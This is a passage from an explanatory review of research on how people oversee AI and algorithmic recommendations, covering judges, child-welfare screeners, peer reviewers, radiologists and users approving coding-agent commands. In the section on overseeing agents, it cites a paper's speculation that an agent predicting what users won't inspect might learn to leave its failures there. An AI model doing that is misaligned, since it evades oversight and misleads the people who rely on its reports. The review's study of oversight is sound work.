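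Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful advice because it comes from a machine, rather than automation bias. That conclusion fits the money the professionals gave up but fits the discrimination less well, since the generic AI turned choices against women. Gaudeul and colleagues also state that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. The same pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI, because someone who prefers male applicants will often agree by accident with an AI that does too.

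Two official summaries of the experiment give different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were "just as likely to follow" an AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both statements fit the data, since the professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent. But readers of the 2024 summary could easily conclude that a biased AI does little damage if a person makes the final decision, while readers of the 2025 summary could conclude that people generally do what the AI suggests.

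The result also seems to conflict with the American résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. The applicants in that experiment were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to disagree with the AI. The European professionals had just thought about which traits they preferred, knew how their AI treated gender and nationality, and chose between applicants who differed in several ways. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither figure is a good estimate of what recruiters in general would do.

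In follow-up interviews, 13 of the European professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not express willingness to challenge company guidelines. A company that hires reviewers for their different views on fairness may therefore see little change in its decisions unless it also makes clear that they may act on those views.

### Errors of fact and judgements of harm

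Two reviewers can disagree about whether an image is harmful without either being mistaken, because the answer depends partly on people's values, whereas an emissions figure is right or wrong whoever checks it. Bias in a system's data falls between these cases. Anyone can count the faces from each group in a set of photographs, but people may differ in whether they think to do so and whether the result troubles them.

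Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three online experiments with 769 participants in total. Chen, Jang and Sundar showed participants a prototype AI that supposedly recognised emotions, along with examples of its training photographs. In some versions, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. Most participants noticed no bias in the photographs. They were more likely to suspect it after seeing the system misread Black people's expressions.

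The last experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Their advantage was therefore mainly in noticing data that portrayed their own group badly, and a reviewer from another group might notice a different skew. This is some of the more direct evidence that a demographically mixed panel could catch flaws that a uniform one would miss, although each participant judged the system alone.

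In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' demographic and psychological traits helped predict how harmful they found a prompt, as did the prompt's content. The role of background depended on the prompt's subject. For example, raters' political affiliation was related to how they rated prompts involving harm to children. These factors together explained only about 31% of the variation in ratings, so a person's background is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular prompt.

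*Just a strange pic* (2025) tested whether gender differences in ratings of AI-generated images arise because women react to images of women. The gender difference in harm scores stayed almost the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related items, many of which depicted women. Assigning women to review only sexual content would therefore miss much of the difference.

Many of these disagreements are small. For example, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) includes an image that an AI generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Of 25 raters, 14 called it moderately harmful and ten chose the next point up the scale. White women most often gave the higher score, while White men, Black men and Black women most often gave the lower one. With 25 raters spread over so many combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, some groups may consist of one person,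 whose score is little evidence of how anyone else would rate the image.

Small differences between groups can still decide whether an organisation allows or blocks an output. Suppose 70% of people in one group would block an image, and 40% of people in another would. If three people vote separately and the majority decides, a panel from the first group blocks the image 78% of the time and a panel from the second 35% of the time. By choosing the panel, the organisation in effect chooses a standard of harm, because neither panel is making a factual error of the kind a reviewer makes by accepting a wrong emissions figure.

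Researchers can turn part of the disagreement into a question of fact. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The second answer is a prediction, which researchers can check against other people's actual answers. A reviewer who finds an image harmless but correctly predicts that many others will find it harmful is doing part of the job well.

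### Panels of people who differ

Scientific peer review is one of the few settings where researchers can compare thousands of small panels. *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2024) used the reviews of nearly 5,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviewers wrote their reviews before seeing each other's.

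The researchers compared pairs of reviewers of the same paper. For example, if two senior researchers and one junior researcher reviewed a paper, the two seniors were a similar pair, and each senior formed a mixed pair with the junior. Comparing pairs within a paper prevents an unusual paper from distorting the result. The researchers also adjusted for how well each reviewer's own publications matched the paper, since a reviewer from another field may add variety but know less about the subject.

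They measured how much of the paper's content and how many review criteria, such as clarity and originality, each pair covered, and how much the two reviews repeated each other.

| How the two reviewers differed | Covered more | Repeated each other less |
|---|---|---|
| Research topic | Yes | Yes |
| Seniority | Yes | Yes |
| Publication network | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation | No evidence | Yes |
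| Geographical region | No evidence | No evidence |

Two reviewers have different "publication networks" if they have never written a paper together and have no co-author in common. The pattern suggests that differences in professional experience matter more than where people live. A hospital could apply this by pairing a radiologist with a surgeon instead of with a radiologist from another city. But the study did not examine sex or ethnicity, and its measures come from automated text analysis. Two reviews that cover more ground and overlap less could still both miss the paper's worst mistake.

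Goyal and colleagues also summarise earlier work on groups. Abma-Schouten and colleagues (2023) found that panels mixing academics, health professionals, patients and policymakers raised a wider range of arguments about research proposals, mostly about the work's value to society. Similarly, in the studies of harm ratings, people's backgrounds affected what they cared about. Sommers (2006) found that racially diverse mock juries shared more information. This could help a review panel whose members each hold a different piece of evidence against an AI's answer, though sharing more information does not guarantee a better verdict.

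Evidence on work teams is harder to interpret. In a 1989 study of 199 banks, also summarised by Goyal and colleagues, Bantel and Jackson found that banks whose managers had more varied professional expertise were more innovative. But innovative banks may attract or seek out more varied managers, and producing new ideas is a different job from finding faults in someone else's. None of these studies of peer review, juries, research panels or banks tested how well people oversee AI.

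Very few studies seem to have randomly assigned people to mixed or similar teams and then counted the AI errors that each team caught. Chiang and colleagues found that diverse groups followed an AI less often, but they sorted the groups by diversity only after forming them. Goyal and colleagues explain that a large randomised study is difficult to run in peer review and can raise ethical concerns. A laboratory experiment would face fewer such obstacles. Suppose that both members miss 40% of planted errors in similar pairs and 25% in mixed pairs, as in the earlier example with correlations of 0.6 and 0. If each pair reviewed one error, an experiment with about 150 pairs of each kind, or 600 people, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Beck and colleagues recruited far more people than that to check emissions figures. The experiment would test reviewers who work separately,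 and teams that discuss their decisions would need another.

### AI as the different reviewer

An organisation that can't find a suitably different person might add an AI reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which have since been superseded. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms for correctness, importance and supporting evidence.

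The AI reviewers performed well individually. GPT-5.2's criticisms met the highest standard on all three criteria 60% of the time, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer. Its criticisms were less often correct (86% against 92%), but the correct ones were more often important.

As a group, the AI reviewers were much less varied than the human reviewers. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and counted a match if both criticisms found the same fault with the same part of the paper. Two AI reviewers matched on 20.9% of pairs, about six times the 3.4% for two humans.

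The sixfold difference is partly due to the AI reviews being shorter. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while humans averaged 8.8. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, four of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%, but if they each make nine and agree on all of them, only nine of 81 match, or 11%. Allowing for this roughly halves the ratio, but the AIs still repeated each other about three times as much as people did, even though they came from three companies.

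Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review, which suggests that a single reviewer misses many flaws. If reviewers found flaws independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, one reviewer would catch about 26% of the flaws, two together would catch 45%, and three would catch 59%. The true rates would be lower if reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws, and higher if many of the unmatched criticisms were mistaken or trivial. Even as rough estimates, these figures are a strong reason to use more than one reviewer for work as complex as a scientific paper.

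One AI reviewer could fill a place on a panel about as well as another person. It raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, almost the same share as a second human, although it made only half as many criticisms. It matched a human on 5.1% of pairs, close to the 3.4% for two humans. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms appeared in no human review of the paper, and scientists judged 82% of those correct.

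Replacing all the human reviewers with AI would be riskier. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. An editor who saw three AI reviews of the same section could easily assume that they had checked it thoroughly when they had missed a fault that a human would have found.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the same tendency in reviews of 60 papers submitted to another machine-learning conference. On a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 and human reviews 0.811. This measure picks up shared wording as well as shared ideas, but the gap was clearer in the sections on weaknesses and questions. The AIs' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with each other and only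 0.15 with human scores. A low correlation with human scores is not valuable by itself, since random scores would correlate even less. The better reason to add an AI is Kim and colleagues' evidence that the unmatched criticisms were mostly correct.

The scientists in that study most often complained that the AI did not know what was normal in a field. In one case, it criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, ordinarily keep within their collaboration. The scientists also praised the AI for reading the computer code submitted with a paper, which one of them admitted to not doing regularly because it took so long. A specialist and an AI may therefore make a good pair, if the specialist still looks for problems the AI has not raised.

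This may work less well when the output under review also comes from an AI. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers' training differed from that of the authors whose work they reviewed. If a company uses the same model, or a similar one, to write a report and to check it, the checking model may rate mistakes as plausible for the same reason that the writing model made them.

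## Workplace records: how often reviewers depart from AI recommendations

Most participants in these experiments knew that a wrong answer would not harm a defendant, patient or child. Courts, welfare offices and software companies keep records of what reviewers do when their decisions have real consequences. These records usually contain both the AI's recommendation and the final decision, so it is easy to count how often the two differ, but the records seldom show which was right.

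Without that, a low override rate could mean either that reviewers defer to the system or that the system is usually right. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones. This reviewer accepts 75% of recommendations from a system that is wrong in 40% of cases and, working just as carefully, 97% from a system that is wrong in 1% of cases. Someone who rejects 3 in every 100 cases at random, without reading them, also accepts 97%. Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing the right answer for at least some cases, as in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions.

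### Judges and risk scores in Virginia

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the 25% with the lowest risk out of jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for factors such as age, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total was low enough, the cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment", which usually meant probation. The checklist was much simpler than modern AI, but judges still had to decide whether to follow its recommendation, as reviewers of AI do.

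*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed 44% of these recommendations. Judges could ignore one without permission and usually without explanation. Virginia required written reasons only for sentences outside the state's guidelines, and a low score widened the range of sentences that counted as within them, so a judge could still give a low-risk defendant the usual jail term without explaining why.

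Even 44% overstates the score's influence, because judges would have spared some of these defendants anyway. They spared 16% of the defendants whose scores were too high for a recommendation. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were alike in age, record and guideline sentence. Those just below it, who qualified for the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

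This effect was largest in the first two years. In most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the share of low-risk defendants judges diverted from custody fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The novelty and the training may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found it uninformative. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38% of Virginia judges relied mainly on their own experience, and another judge compared using the score to going to a psychic.

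Not all of these departures should be counted as errors. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier spells in custody, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of custody by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of their study (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young, and whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing.

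Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than White defendants in the same position. Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that judges had spotted risks the tool had missed. A second risk score, which they built from more detailed records, did not predict which recommendations judges rejected. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell after the tool was introduced.

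The records also leave some doubt about who made these decisions. Nearly 90% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, in which the prosecutor often negotiated the sentence and the judge only approved it. About 30% of the defendants who appeared eligible had no score on file, sometimes because court staff had not filled in the form.

### Recommendations as political cover

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for those with high scores and changed nothing for those with low scores. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24% overall. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if the person offended again, and several judges told them so. If they are right, the score influenced judges more by protecting them from blame than by informing them.

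Evidence from bail hearings fits this explanation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions.

Elections also affect adherence, but in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. The algorithm presumably did not improve before elections, so a rise in adherence is poor evidence that reviewers have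 learned to use a tool well.

### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Bail is a good setting for measuring the quality of overrides because the judge's legal task is narrow. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. They are not supposed to be lenient because a defendant is young, a motive that complicates the Virginia results.

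If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the people whom only the lenient judges released to estimate roughly how those whom the strict judges detained would have behaved. From this they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions and released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They kept the share the same because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, whatever their skill.

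On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court administrator could not have told them apart by override rates alone. The two groups were also similar in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. With only 62 judges in the study, the top 10% is about six people, so this difference could easily be chance.

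The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict a good deal. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

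*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI and judicial decisions, including the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges who did not see it. A further analysis found that the score made more mistakes than judges working alone, often by recommending cash bail unnecessarily. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that the score had little effect on judges' decisions, so in most of the cases where they followed it, they would probably have decided the same way without it.

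Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far shows little sign of over-reliance by judges, citing high override rates and the score's declining influence in Virginia. This is a fair reading of the court studies, but it does not show that judges are good at catching errors. A judge who overrides three recommendations in ten may still follow most of the wrong ones, as many in the mid-Atlantic city apparently did.

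The conclusion also rests on a few tools, nearly all American and most of them simple points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies were rated at serious risk of bias. A fluent memo from a language model about a defendant might be harder to ignore than a number on a worksheet, given that written reasons made tutors as vulnerable to wrong advice as online workers were.

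### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault caused the Allegheny child-welfare office's screening tool to show some incorrect scores in its first year. Researchers could later recalculate the scores that screeners should have seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares those scores with the scores shown and with what staff did.

Staff overrode 34% of the tool's "mandatory" labels by screening out the report instead of investigating it, although this required a supervisor's approval. They overrode 43% of the labels that were mistaken. The county reports that staff overrode a quarter of mandatory labels in another early study.

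Staff were therefore slightly more sceptical of wrong labels than of right ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. If up to half of the labels were wrong, their sensitivity (d′) was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with more than 2 for the imaginary reviewers A and B. Many of the mistakes were small, however. A screener could not be expected to notice that a family shown as an 18 should have been a 17.

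Screeners did far better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Among the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second. Since investigators never see the score, this is fairly independent evidence that the screeners had picked the right families.

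One possible weakness is that some records changed after the call, for instance when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations prompted such changes, the changes could have raised the recalculated scores of the families that staff chose to investigate. According to the paper, these changes matter less than the fault itself.

The tool still changed which reports staff investigated. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have correctly labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, so the extra high-scoring families took the place of other families. The share probably stayed level because the county was already investigating as many families as it could.

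Two things probably helped staff resist wrong scores. They could open the county's records themselves, which were correct even where the tool had misread them, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The paper leaves open whether people who learn the job with the tool already in use would do as well.

### Police, doctors and hiring managers

Sometimes an override leaves no trace in the records. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff in both showed considerable resistance to algorithmic tools. Where the tools were adopted, staff kept using their own judgement in less visible parts of the job, where it was harder to hold them to account. For example, the records would show that a police officer who drove to the block the software picked had complied, whatever the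 officer did there.

In medicine, departures from written guidelines raise the same question as departures from an algorithm, though the guidelines are not AI. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies with differing results. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that the managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires.

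### Approving an AI agent's actions

A programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

Users may be reading the plans but approving the commands without checking them. Or the plans may need more correction, since a good plan depends on what the user wants and most commands are routine. To find out whether people were checking commands, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

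The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue, but some of it could come from testers who approve everything quickly and so reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they would not have had to deal with the consequences of a destroyed database. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did the job badly. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low for a command meant to be obviously dangerous.

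The 97% also leaves out actions that users had approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without their approval each time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users let the agent run without any manual approval more often as they gained experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

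That may well be right, but not every interruption is a challenge. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. Users who have switched off approvals can object while the agent is working only by interrupting it. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

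### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities a supervisor needs.

On one account, a person overseeing an agent has to keep track of a long plan, notice when a step looks wrong, and know the work well enough to say why. But the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and people get used to approving its constant requests without looking. The agent also does the work that would have kept their skills up. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

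Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make problems even harder to spot. An agent that can predict what its user won't inspect might also learn to leave its failures there.

The paper argues a position and reports no new measurements. Its evidence varies in how closely it fits the claim. For example, one study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is a different task from checking an agent's work. The paper presents the feedback loop, a prediction about training, as a possibility. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and researchers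 have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work.

Fatigue and loss of skill are separate problems. Fatigue can set in within an hour, and a break may cure it. Skill fades over months or years, and a reviewer who no longer understands the code is not much use even when rested. The experiment with paid testers supports the claim about fatigue but could not measure loss of skill, because it followed each tester for only one session.

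One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a plan. Anthropic's experienced users may have adapted successfully, if their interruptions stop the actions that matter. They could equally have stopped looking at most of what the agent does. Researchers could test this by planting a dangerous action in the work of both new and experienced users, since counting interruptions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

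Virginia's judges relied on their tool less as the years passed, which is the opposite of growing dependence. But they still had to work out each sentence themselves, so they kept practising that skill. Allegheny offers a closer test. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill, screeners who have only ever worked with the score should be worse at noticing a faulty score than colleagues who learned the job without it.

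### Comparing the settings

It is tempting to line these workplaces up and look for the conditions that make people challenge a machine.

| | Virginia judges | Allegheny screeners | Claude Code users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Divert from custody | Investigate ("mandatory") | Approve a command |
| Followed | 44% | 66% | 97% |
| Workload | One sentence at a time | Over 80 decisions a day across the office | Dozens or hundreds of requests a day |
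| Needed in order to depart | Usually nothing | Supervisor's approval | One click |
| Feedback | If the defendant reoffends, perhaps years later | None on what happened to the family | At once if something visibly breaks |

Workload seems to fit the pattern, since people who face more decisions agree with the AI more often. But the programmers, who could refuse with a click and had the quickest feedback, refused far less often than the screeners, who had to persuade a supervisor. Taken at face value, the table would suggest that making objections difficult and withholding feedback on results encourages reviewers to object.

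The more likely explanation is that the settings differ in too many other ways. Most of an agent's commands are probably fine, so a careful programmer should approve nearly all of them, while a judge may reject a recommendation without thinking it inaccurate. The tasks also differ. Judges and screeners forecast what someone will do, while programmers check something that is already in front of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts of this kind, while research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where people can in principle find the right answer. Programmers often choose their own tools, whereas the state gave judges theirs.

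Comparisons within one workplace are more informative, so the score cutoffs in Virginia and the near-random assignment of bail cases are especially useful. An organisation could also create such a comparison itself. Allegheny County, for instance, could tell a randomly chosen half of its screeners what became of the families they referred or turned away. After a year, it could give both halves a set of old reports from the period of faulty scores and count the errors each half caught.

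## Interviews, surveys and incident reports: why reviewers object or stay silent

Workplace records show how often people depart from an AI's recommendation, but rarely why. A caseworker who accepts a doubtful score may agree with it, or may not have time for an argument with a supervisor. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, but people may not know or may not mention what influenced them, as with the analysts in Anthropic's experiment.

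### What graders said about checking an AI's marks

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops with 12 people with experience marking student work, half of them computer scientists and half psychologists. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university regulations required a person to oversee the system.

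Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they could not finish and that this took more effort than ordinary marking. The answers were laid out like the exam papers they knew, and one participant described falling back into old habits. Afterwards, participants thought it would be better to check only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, and those that decided whether a student failed.

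Many participants felt that the AI had given them extra work, and some felt useless, bored or tired. They were also unsure who was responsible for a wrong mark. One thought a person had to be responsible, since "we can't say it is the AI". Another felt safer because the AI shared the responsibility. In Skitka's flight simulation, however, the students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors.

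One participant looked for answers that the AI had marked too generously and felt bad about correcting them, because the students would otherwise have kept their marks. Another member of the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the others. If reviewers dislike taking something away from people, they may correct harsh errors more readily than lenient ones. The Greek teachers in the earlier marking experiment did correct harsh marks more fully, although they may have had other reasons.

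All four groups wanted company in the task, whether from other reviewers, the students or the AI. One group designed a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share odd or funny answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it encouraged people to recheck every answer.

The workshop participants were 12 people aged 20 to 32 who tried an unfamiliar job for 20 minutes. No student's grade depended on them, and they had no manager to worry about. The researchers collected experiences and design ideas, so the workshops cannot show whether guilt or boredom changed how many errors anyone caught.

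### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with an AI

Radiologists have more to lose because they can be sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could later find out that the radiologist had dismissed a warning.

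Surveys of this kind show that the fear is common, but not whether it is justified. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public. They acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one of whom had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what the participants learned about the AI. For the brain bleed, the results were:

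| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its "all clear" results were wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

With five groups of roughly 260 people, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75% could not. Jurors therefore judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something that an AI has found than for missing it without an AI. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

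The way the radiologist works with the AI also affects perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 follow-up in which 282 participants considered the same brain bleed. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when they had looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

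The second radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the experiment cannot show which of these impressed participants. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a second look would also reduce blame when the AI misses the problem.

These results give a radiologist who fears being sued a reason to agree whenever the AI flags something. A radiologist who overrules the AI and is wrong is in the worst position before a jury. Accepting a false alarm leads to another scan, which may be expensive and worrying for the patient but is less likely to end in court. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing are so severe that radiologists have an incentive not to do it.

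When the AI finds nothing, liability may instead encourage needless challenges. Half the participants still blamed a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken "all clear", so a radiologist worried about liability has reason to order another test even when they agree with the AI that the scan is clean. In the earlier model of when objecting is worthwhile, the first effect raises C, the penalty for a mistaken challenge, and the second raises S, the penalty for silence. Whether or not the AI finds something, ordering another test is usually the legally safer choice.

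### Unusual advice about treatment

Legal scholars, including Price and colleagues, suggested that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following AI treatment advice tailored to a patient, because courts tend to favour standard care. A doctor might then reject good advice just because it is unusual.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this idea on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. The later study recruited German physicians as well as members of the public because the opinion of a court-appointed medical expert often decides a case in Germany.

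Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. This table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received:

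| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points, whether the doctor gave a standard or a non-standard dose. Among German physicians, it raised the rating by 0.76 points for a non-standard dose, but the 0.24-point difference for a standard dose could be due to chance. An AI's support can therefore make an unusual treatment look more reasonable, much as a low risk score may have helped Virginia's judges justify leniency.

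When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated a doctor who accepted its advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the two ratings were close enough that Tacconelli and colleagues call them equivalent. They conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

The evidence for equivalence is weaker among the physicians. The 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from −0.20 to 0.75, so they could have favoured accepting the non-standard advice as strongly as they favoured accepting the standard advice (0.72). The analysis excluded about 43% of all participants, who failed attention checks or did not finish.

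In every version of these experiments, the patient was harmed, and participants answered alone, without the discussion a real jury has. Most malpractice claims are settled out of court. Doctors also act on what they believe about the law, so a doctor who expects jurors to punish unusual treatment may still reject the AI's advice, even if jurors would not punish the doctor for following it.

### Pressure from an employer

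A manager's reaction may matter more to reviewers from day to day than a possible lawsuit. Psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation, is relevant because a reviewer who disputes an AI's output may also be criticising the manager who bought the system. Like the rewards and penalties in the earlier model, psychological safety should affect how readily reviewers object, but not how well they choose what to object to.

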